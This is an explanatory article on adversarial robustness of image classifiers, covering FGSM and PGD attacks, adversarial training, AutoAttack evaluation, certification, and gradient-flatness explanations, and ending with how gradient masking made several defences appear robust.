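# Why adversarially trained networks resist attack, and how their robustness is certified

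## Perturbation balls, attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In a case from *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a neural network recognises a photograph of a pig but labels it an airliner after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first observed such examples in deep networks in 2013. Many proposed defences have since failed. Adversarial training, which teaches the network on inputs altered to fool it, is one of the few that has stayed mostly effective under stronger attacks. Certification aims to prove that no small alteration of a given input changes the network's answer.

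Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, and much of it from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and airplane, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. Clean accuracy is the share of the unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly.

### Scores, margin and loss

A classifier turns an input x into one number per class, its scores (the literature also says logits), and predicts the class with the highest. Write f_i(x) for the score of class i and y for the correct class. The margin is the correct class's score minus the best score among the others:

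m(x) = f_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of f_i(x)

A positive margin means a correct prediction, and the decision boundary lies where the margin is zero. If a picture of a cat scores 4.0 for cat, 3.1 for dog and less for everything else, the margin is 4.0 − 3.1 = 0.9, and an attacker has to reduce it to zero to reach the boundary.

Training cannot work on the count of correct answers directly, because the count stays flat under tiny changes to the weights and then jumps. It minimises a smooth loss instead, normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it in a form that makes the link to the margin visible:

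L = log(1 + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(f_i(x) − f_y(x)))

The cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between class scores. With two classes, a margin of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.34, and a margin of zero gives 0.69. Raising the loss is therefore a workable way to reduce the margin, which is why most attacks try to increase the loss.

### The perturbation ball

An input x′ usually counts as a "slightly altered" version of x if it lies in a perturbation ball around x, the set of all inputs whose distance from x is at most ε. The distance depends on the norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change to any single number in the image. In the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number.

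A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 values in all, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 levels becomes 8/255. An ℓ∞ radius of ε = 8/255 lets each value move up or down independently by as much as 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. For example, a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

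The common ℓ2 radius for the same images is 0.5, which limits the combined size of the changes across all colour values. An attacker could change only one colour value by half the full range, or change every value by just over 2 levels. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why changes as small as 8 levels can matter. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every term raises the score, for a total increase of ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m (here only) is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the increase is about 96m. The direction of each change has to be chosen to match the weights, because random changes of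 the same size mostly cancel. They would typically shift the score by less than 2m if the weights were all of similar size.

The ball also matches human perception imperfectly. Goodfellow and colleagues justified an ℓ∞ limit by the precision of the data. Because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, a sensible classifier should ignore differences below that. A radius of 8/255 is eight times as large, so this argument does not justify it. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), even simple detection algorithms spot images altered by a standard attack at this radius almost every time. Small rotations and shifts that a person would barely notice generally fall outside the ball. The ball is best treated as a precise, convenient stand-in for "looks the same" that makes proofs possible.

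### How an attack searches the ball

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attack adjusts an image to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed. Backpropagation supplies the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the pixels.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. This single step maximizes the loss within the ball if the loss is linear there, but it can miss the maximum if the loss curves.

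Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the slope afresh each time:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here θ stands for the weights, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. In the ℓ∞ case, the projection clips each value separately. With ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, the colour value of 100 from the earlier example can range from 92 to 108. If the attack starts from a random point in the ball where this value is 105, a positive gradient moves it to 107 in the first step. A second positive gradient would move it to 109, which is clipped to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step moves the value to 106. All 3,072 values move at once, and the attack succeeds if the margin becomes negative. In the ℓ2 case, the step follows the direction of the gradient itself,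 and the projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

### The min-max objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in the ball of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ with the highest loss for each training image. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that make this worst loss small on average (E is the average over the data). If the worst loss in a ball is small enough, every point in that ball is classified correctly.

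One training step goes as follows. The program draws a batch of labelled images. It runs PGD on each of them against the network's current weights; for CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 within ε = 8, from a random start. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images x + δ*, and takes an ordinary descent step:

θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

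where η is the learning rate. The perturbed images have then served their purpose. By the time the same photograph comes round again the weights have changed, and PGD has to search anew.

The update treats δ* as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the function at the maximising point. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, since networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) have kinks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The case for the method is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They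 took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better than PGD, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

Adversarial training is slow because seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes through the network to every weight update. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that the total computation grows roughly with the number of steps. Training against FGSM alone would take far less computation, but it can lead to gradient masking, where attacks that follow the gradient no longer find adversarial examples that still exist.

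Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% against 20 steps. An ordinary network's accuracy typically falls to about zero at this radius.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs the network gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share of inputs it gets right that lie within ε of a decision boundary. For the network above, the natural error is 12.7% and the boundary error is at least 41.5%. Their method, TRADES, trains on the clean loss plus a weighted penalty on the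 difference between the network's predictions for the clean and the perturbed image. The weight sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The two can conflict, as when a line is divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips is right on every clean point, but a perturbation of at most ε can always change its answer. No perturbation affects a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, but that classifier is wrong half the time.

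### What an attack can establish, and what a proof can

The three figures for the Mądry network, 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8%, come from the same weights under different attacks. Each is a robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains under the strongest attack tried. Each can only be too high, because a better attack may cause errors on images that the network classified correctly under a weaker one.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to make such figures comparable. An image counts as broken if any one of the attacks succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and one searches at random without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose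 output involves no randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. The Mądry network's robust accuracy fell by only 3 points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack has since become the common standard for measuring robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on it. They also accept results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, because a fixed test favours defences that happen to suit it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found average accuracies of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust across the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for ℓ∞ 8/255. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

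A verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the entire ball. If that bound is above zero, the ball contains no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier completes such a proof. It may understate the network's robustness, because a proof can fail on an image that is in fact safe, but it cannot overstate it. Zhang (2021), in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, explains that attacks give an upper bound on robustness and verification gives a lower bound. The true robustness lies between the two, and its exact value is usually unknown.

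Suppose a network correctly classifies 85 of 100 test images. An attack breaks 33 of the 85, so robust accuracy measured by this attack is 52%. A verifier proves 31 of the remaining 52 safe, so certified accuracy is 31%. The other 21 images are undecided: each either has an adversarial example that the attack missed or is safe but the verifier could not prove it. If a stronger attack then breaks 4 of the 21 and a better verifier proves another 6 safe, the range for the same network's true robust accuracy on these images narrows from 31–52% to 37–48%.

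Real brackets can be far narrower than this, or too wide to be useful. Melis and colleagues trained two networks of the same seven-layer design for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained the first with certification in mind. The verifier certified 35.84% of images for that network, and 36.69% survived AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The second network, which had ordinary adversarial training, did better both on clean images (73.55% against 53.69%) and under AutoAttack (41.99%). But the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and Melis and colleagues put the network's certified accuracy at roughly zero. The second network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody has proved it.

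Adversarial training therefore leaves two questions open. The first is what changes inside the network so that it still classifies half or more of the images correctly under attacks that defeat an ordinary classifier. The second is how to prove that the classification stays correct at every point of a ball. Attacks cannot test every point, because even counting only images that an 8-bit file can store, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a typical CIFAR-10 picture contains 17 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits.

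## Flatter loss around each input

The geometric account of adversarial training concerns how the loss changes as the image changes and the weights stay fixed. A network resists attack if its loss starts low and rises slowly in every direction within the perturbation ball. The rise depends on the input gradient, which is the slope of the loss at the original image, and the input curvature, which is how fast that gradient changes as the image moves. Several groups have measured reductions in both under adversarial training, but it is harder to establish that these reductions cause the robustness rather than merely accompany it.

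### The linear case

With two classes, a linear classifier has the margin m(x) = y(w·x + b), where y is +1 or −1 for the two labels, w holds one weight per input and b is a constant. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation again moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, at a cost of ε|w_i| for input i:

min over δ in the ball of m(x + δ) = m(x) − ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The formula is exact. For 3,072 inputs with weights of size 0.01, ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, and at ε = 8/255 the margin drops by 0.96. A picture with a margin of 0.9, such as the earlier cat, would end at −0.06, on the wrong side of the boundary. Dividing the margin by ‖w‖₁ gives the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary, here 0.029, or about 7.5 of the 255 levels. The size of the perturbation needed to reach the boundary depends only on this ratio, because multiplying w and b by ten multiplies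 both the margin and the drop by ten without moving the boundary.

For an ℓ2 ball, the drop is ε‖w‖₂, the radius times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. With the same weights and the usual radius of 0.5, the drop is 0.28. The norm that measures the weights is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does to logistic regression, which is a linear classifier with the cross-entropy loss. The loss on the worst perturbation is

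log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m(x)))

This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep weights small. But weight decay penalizes large weights on every image, whereas the penalty in the adversarial loss is inside the exponential and fades once the margin comfortably exceeds ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the difference when they trained small nonlinear networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, while weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% error on its training data.

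The linear case also indicates which weights adversarial training tends to keep. Each input x_i contributes w_i·E[y·x_i] − ε|w_i| to the average worst-case margin. Weight on an input can therefore raise this margin only if the input's average association with the label, |E[y·x_i]|, is larger than ε. An ordinary classifier can benefit from thousands of pixels that are each weakly associated with the label. When those associations are smaller than ε, weight on the pixels lowers the average worst-case margin, so adversarial training tends to push it towards zero.

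### Penalties on the input gradient

A deep network is not linear, but over a small enough ball its loss nearly is:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x)

The loss gradient now takes the place of the weight vector. An attacker can raise the loss by at most about ε‖∇L(x)‖₁ in an ℓ∞ ball and ε‖∇L(x)‖₂ in an ℓ2 ball. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that if half the training loss comes from clean images and half from attacked ones, then for small ε this is roughly equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty of ε/2 times the norm of the gradient. Training on attacked images alone doubles the weight of the penalty. For ℓ2 attacks, the penalty is a regulariser that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 because they expected a less sensitive classifier to do better on new data.

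In the same work, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave a reason why ordinary networks are so steep. Programmers usually start training with random weights of size about 1/√d for a neuron with d inputs, so that signals keep a steady scale from layer to layer. The sum of the absolute values of these d weights grows like √d. The researchers proved that the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient also grows like √d at the start of training for nearly all standard feedforward designs, whatever their layout. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its initial gradient norm is seven times as large by this rule. The dependence on input size persisted after training and weakened only under strong regularisation. They also found that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could improve clean accuracy a little, but made the gradients much larger.

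Adversarial training makes these gradients much smaller. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured them on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, the average ℓ1 norm was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, the averages were 3,013 and 57, respectively. For the adversarially trained Swin Transformer, the norm averaged 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded.

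### Boundary length and sparse gradients

The gradient penalty is an approximation for small ε. For two classes there is an exact counterpart, provided that one counts errors directly and leaves the cross-entropy aside. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved that

adversarial error = clean error + ε · Per_ε

where ε · Per_ε is the boundary error of Zhang and colleagues, the share of data classified correctly but closer than ε to the boundary. Bungert and colleagues treat Per_ε as a kind of perimeter, for a simple reason. A strip of width ε along a curve has an area of roughly ε times the curve's length, so dividing by ε leaves the length, weighted here by how much data lies nearby. Adversarial training in this setting looks for a boundary that separates the classes and is short where the data is dense. Through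 empty regions it can wander freely.

*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) showed that, as ε shrinks to zero, adversarial training selects the classifier with the shortest boundary among those with the lowest possible clean error, so it no longer sacrifices clean accuracy for a shorter boundary. This result holds under certain conditions, and one sufficient condition is that the shortest boundary is smooth enough.

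How length is measured depends on the attacker's norm. For ℓ2 attacks it is ordinary length. For ℓ∞ attacks each piece of boundary is weighted by the ℓ1 norm of the unit vector perpendicular to it, so in two dimensions a diagonal piece counts 1.41 times as much as an equally long piece parallel to an axis. This favors boundaries that run parallel to the axes and gradients that involve few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, used this to explain a pattern that others had observed for years in saliency maps, which show, pixel by pixel, how strongly the score of a class responds to a change. These maps look like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they are sparse and follow the shapes in the picture.

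The theorem applies to two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer, as the amount of data and the number of neurons grow without limit while ε and the weight decay shrink at matched rates. Along a subsequence, the trained networks converge to a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, it minimizes the sum of the average dual norm of its gradient (ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks) and a measure of its complexity.

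This explanation predicts that training against ℓ2 attacks should not make the gradient sparse. Lunk and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50. They measured sparsity with an index that is 0 when all components of the gradient are equally large and 1 when only one differs from zero. Training against ℓ∞ attacks raised the index, and more so for larger ε. Training against ℓ2 attacks made the network more robust but did not raise the index, and weight decay alone hardly changed it. In a one-hidden-layer network that distinguished frogs from ships, the index was 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training.

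The sparsity is approximate, since most components are tiny but few are exactly zero. The theorem concerns a close variant of adversarial training that matches the standard form only when the loss is a direct count of errors, and the support for deep networks is experimental. Still, the gradient-penalty view predicted a side effect that nobody had trained for, and correctly predicted which norm it depends on. This is good evidence that adversarial training acts as such a penalty. It doesn't establish how much of the robustness comes from the penalty, and the ℓ2 result shows that a network can become robust without sparse gradients.

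### Curvature

The slope at the original image understates the danger if the loss bends upwards on the way out. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, added the next term of the expansion:

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + g·r + ½ r·Hr

Here g is the input gradient and H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 rows and columns. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along 3,072 mutually perpendicular directions. Write ν for the largest eigenvalue and u for its direction, a vector of length 1. Let c be the loss gap, meaning the amount by which the loss has to rise before the classifier errs. With two classes the error starts at a loss of 0.69. If the quadratic formula holds, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation r* that fools the classifier satisfies

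(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

A step of length a raises the loss by at most ‖g‖a + ½νa², and no step can fool the classifier until that sum reaches c, so the lower bound is the length at which the sum equals c. The upper bound is the distance along u at which the loss has risen by c.

For a gradient norm ‖g‖ of 1 and a loss gap c of 0.5, the lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs is c/‖g‖ = 0.50 when the loss has no curvature. The bound falls to 0.41 at curvature ν = 1 and to 0.23 at ν = 10. An attacker may therefore need less than half as large a perturbation at ν = 10 as with no curvature, even though the loss gap and gradient norm at the image are the same.

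The two bounds are equal when the gradient points exactly along the most curved direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a scale where 1 is perfect and two random directions would score about 0.02. The average was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it. In the example with ν = 10, the upper bound is 0.28 at an alignment of 0.43 and 0.24 at 0.90, so the bounds are fairly tight.

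To see how adversarial training changes the curvature, they took an ordinary ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it on adversarial examples for 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary. Starting from a trained network separates the effect of the adversarial examples from other differences between two training runs. They estimated the eigenvalues from how much the gradient changed over a short distance. The exact second derivative would be misleading, because a ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear and bend only where the pieces meet. Averaged over 100 test images, the ordinary network had a few very large eigenvalues and thousands near zero, and fine-tuning sharply reduced the large ones.

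The effect is visible in how attacks perform. At ε = 4/255, the ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy against the single step of FGSM and 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, the slope at the input already points to the worst place in the ball, so further steps gain little. More recently, *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reported a similar association. It replaces the training loss with a quadratic upper bound, and across 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images the largest eigenvalue was generally smaller than without the bound.

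All of this is correlation. To test for cause, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, a method they named CURE. It adds to the ordinary loss a multiple of

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z has length 1 and points along the sign of the gradient, and h is a fixed step. The penalty is large when the gradient changes over that step. One direction suffices because the gradient tends to lie close to the most curved direction. CURE never asks the network to classify a perturbed image correctly. It needs two backward passes per update, against about ten for a strong attack, and they applied it to finished networks for 20 passes through the data.

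An ordinary ResNet-18 had 94.9% accuracy on clean inputs and 0.0% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. CURE, which reduces curvature, gave 81.2% clean accuracy and raised accuracy under attack to 36.3%, about five-sixths of the 43.7% that adversarial training reached with 79.4% clean accuracy. On a wider network, accuracy under attack was 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. The gain from CURE does not appear to come from gradient masking, because on the wider network 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%.

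### Local linearity and stronger attacks

The eigenvalues describe the loss near the image, and the ball may reach further than the quadratic formula holds. Qin and colleagues measured the departure from a straight line over the entire ball:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ in the ball of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

Every perturbation in the ball then obeys

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x)

The bound assumes only that the loss has a gradient at x. In practice it is not a certificate, because γ is estimated with PGD, which may miss the true maximum. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training with four or more PGD steps reduced γ to the order of 0.1. With one or two steps, γ stayed around 10, a failure with separate causes.

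When the loss is cross-entropy, a small γ also limits the slope term in the bound. Qin and colleagues showed that if p is the probability of the correct class at the clean image, then |δ·∇L(x)| is at most √(2γ/p), up to the error of a local quadratic model. This is because cross-entropy levels off at large margins and climbs once the margin turns negative, so a confident prediction cannot become wrong without the loss bending somewhere. Suppose p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. The clean loss is 0.11, the slope can add at most 0.47, and the departure from linearity can add another 0.10, for a total of 0.68. The correct class keeps more than half the probability as long as the loss stays below about 0.69, so the prediction remains correct. With p = 0.6, the same sum is 1.19, which is too high to guarantee a correct prediction.

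The local linearity regulariser (LLR) searches the ball of allowed perturbations around each input for the point where a straight-line prediction of the loss is least accurate, then penalises both the error and the predicted rise in loss at that point. The comparison with other methods used one wide network design and attacks of increasing strength, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The untargeted attack takes 200 steps from each of 20 random starts to raise the score of the highest-scoring wrong class above that of the correct one. The multi-targeted attack runs a separate search for every wrong class.

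| Training method | Clean | 20-step FGSM | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training leads under the first two attacks and comes third under the last. Its accuracy falls 8 points from the weakest attack to the strongest, while the other methods fall 2 to 3. Qin and colleagues suspect that standard adversarial training leaves some gradient masking, which would mean that part of its apparent lead came from an attack failing to find adversarial examples that existed. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy against 39.7% for adversarial training. It used 2 search steps per update instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255,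 every method they tried ended below 8%, and LLR also lost a good deal of clean accuracy.

### Too linear, or not linear enough

These results seem to directly contradict the first influential explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues held that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". They argued that designers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easy to train, and that such networks share the linear model's weakness. As evidence they cited FGSM, which treats the loss as linear yet made one network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 test images. That attack used ε = 0.1 on rescaled data, a much larger radius than is usual now. They expected more nonlinear models to resist attack better, and found some evidence of this in networks whose units respond only near particular points.

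The attack figures for the ordinary ResNet-18 allow a rough division of the blame. Its clean accuracy was about 95%. FGSM brought it down to 38.0%, and PGD to 0.2%. Had the loss been linear throughout the ball, PGD could not have improved on FGSM. So a straight-line attack accounts for more than half of the collapse, and the rest depends on following the bends. (The division is only rough, since a single full-length step can also overshoot a nearer weak spot.)

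Much of the disagreement comes from treating slope and straightness as the same thing. In the linear example, the margin fell by 0.96 because the weights summed to 30.72. A linear classifier with the same margin and a tenth of the total weight would have lost only 0.096, so Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic is about steepness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that when two losses are equally steep, the curved one is easier to attack than the straight one. Both results can be right, and the loss of an ordinary network is both steep and curved.

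The suggested remedy of making networks more nonlinear has not held up. Networks that resist attack are more linear around each image than networks that do not. They still need nonlinearity between images because, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, a linear model cannot stay nearly constant around every training point and still give different points different outputs. A robust network's output has to stay nearly constant within the ball around each image and change in the gaps between balls.

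### Whether flatness causes the robustness

The theorem alone cannot settle this, because it varies ν while holding ‖g‖ and c fixed, whereas training changes all three at once. Curvature is also no more important in the theorem than the gradient. In the worked example, doubling the gradient norm to 2 with no curvature reduces the distance to 0.25, about as much as a curvature of 10 does. The theorem also relies on a quadratic model, for two classes and ℓ2 distance, which need not hold out to the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review that favours the geometric account, cautions that curved boundaries are not in general easier to attack than flat ones, because vulnerability depends on how far away the boundary is. Curvature and vulnerability are observed to go together in trained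 neural networks, but this does not follow from geometry.

Interventions are better evidence. CURE's result shows that lowering curvature is enough to produce a large amount of robustness, but CURE still fell 7.4 points short of adversarial training on ResNet-18, even though its curvature profile closely resembled the one after adversarial fine-tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that higher-order effects or imperfect tuning could explain the shortfall. A later comparison suggests that both contributed. When Qin and colleagues retrained networks with each method on equal terms, using a smooth activation function and a better schedule, the gap narrowed to 3.4 points under their strongest attack.

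LLR closed the gap with adversarial training. Even without its slope term, it reached 49.38% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, slightly above adversarial training. This is not clean evidence that a straighter loss causes robustness, because LLR's penalty includes L(x + δ), the loss at a perturbed image, so LLR partly does what adversarial training does. The slope term mattered more on ImageNet, where removing it reduced accuracy under the untargeted attack from 47.0% to 41.3%. Making the loss straighter was not enough there, and its slope also had to be reduced.

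The experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is the most telling because it used no perturbed images in training. They trained a Swin Transformer on clean ImageNet images, and their only measure to encourage robustness was a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the network kept 51.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was 77.8%, slightly above the adversarially trained network's 77.2%, and each update took about 60% as much computation as in adversarial training.

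Earlier attempts at gradient penalties had done much worse on large datasets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the difference to the activation function. They trained two ResNet-50s in the same way, one with ReLUs and one with GELUs, a smooth alternative. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU network reached 6.8% robust accuracy and the GELU network 30.0%. With adversarial training, they reached 31.6% and 32.6%. The researchers attribute the ReLU network's failure to optimisation. They say its gradient jumps at every kink, so descent on a penalty made from that gradient isn't guaranteed to work, and the network's clean accuracy under the penalty did collapse to 17%. The result also fits the two-part bound. A penalty at the clean image controls only the slope there, so something else has to stop the slope from changing across the ball, and smooth units may do part of this.

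If adversarial training works by flattening the loss near each image, methods that flatten it directly should match adversarial training for small perturbations and fall behind for larger ones, where the local expansion is no longer accurate. Two sets of results show this pattern. The gradient penalty trailed adversarial training by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, although the comparison at the smaller radii favours the penalty because the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises a network's response along a few directions computed from the network's own structure. The resulting networks match 40-step adversarial training up to a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.012 and 3-step training up to 0.02, but multi-step training does better beyond those budgets.

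The interventions are strong evidence that a flatter loss causes most of the robustness at commonly used radii, but they do not show that flatness is the only way to achieve it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network to align its gradients with the edges in the image, with no loss term for gradient size. It reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of what adversarial training achieves. Robustness therefore seems to depend on which parts of the image a network is sensitive to as well as how sensitive it is, and the gradient norm alone does not capture this.

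A flat loss at an image also does not prove that the network is robust there. Multiplying the weights and constant of the earlier linear classifier by ten raises its margin from 0.9 to 9 without moving the boundary, so a change of 7.5 levels still crosses it. At a margin of 9, the cross-entropy has levelled off, and the loss gradient is about 230 times smaller than before. Extrapolating from that slope gives a worst loss within 8/255 of about 0.001, but the actual worst loss is 1.06. The ImageNet measurements include a real example. Ten steps of PGD failed on 0.25% of the images given to the ordinary ResNet-50, and the average gradient norm on those images was 0.03, hundreds of times smaller than on the images that the adversarially trained ResNet-50 defended. AutoAttack then reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.00%.

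## When training hides attacks instead of removing them

Ten PGD steps failed on those few images because the loss around them was nearly flat, which left the attack almost no slope to follow. A steep, jagged loss can also defeat an attack. Suppose the loss climbs from 0.1 to 3 as an image moves 2 levels along the sign of its gradient, then falls back to 0.1 by 8 levels. FGSM moves all 8 levels in one step, so it jumps over an adversarial example and lands where the network is right again. PGD with small steps would probably find the peak, but it can also fail if the slope keeps changing direction. Both the flat and the jagged loss are cases of gradient masking, where the measured robust accuracy is high only because the attack searches poorly.

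### Defences with unusable gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine supposedly withstood an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Some put a step without a useful derivative in front of the network. Others added randomness, so that the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next, or ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

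One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for higher values. Its designers wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Because the encoding changes in jumps, its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the network forwards but substituted a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. At a radius of 0.031, about 8/255, their attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 50% to 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The attack cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

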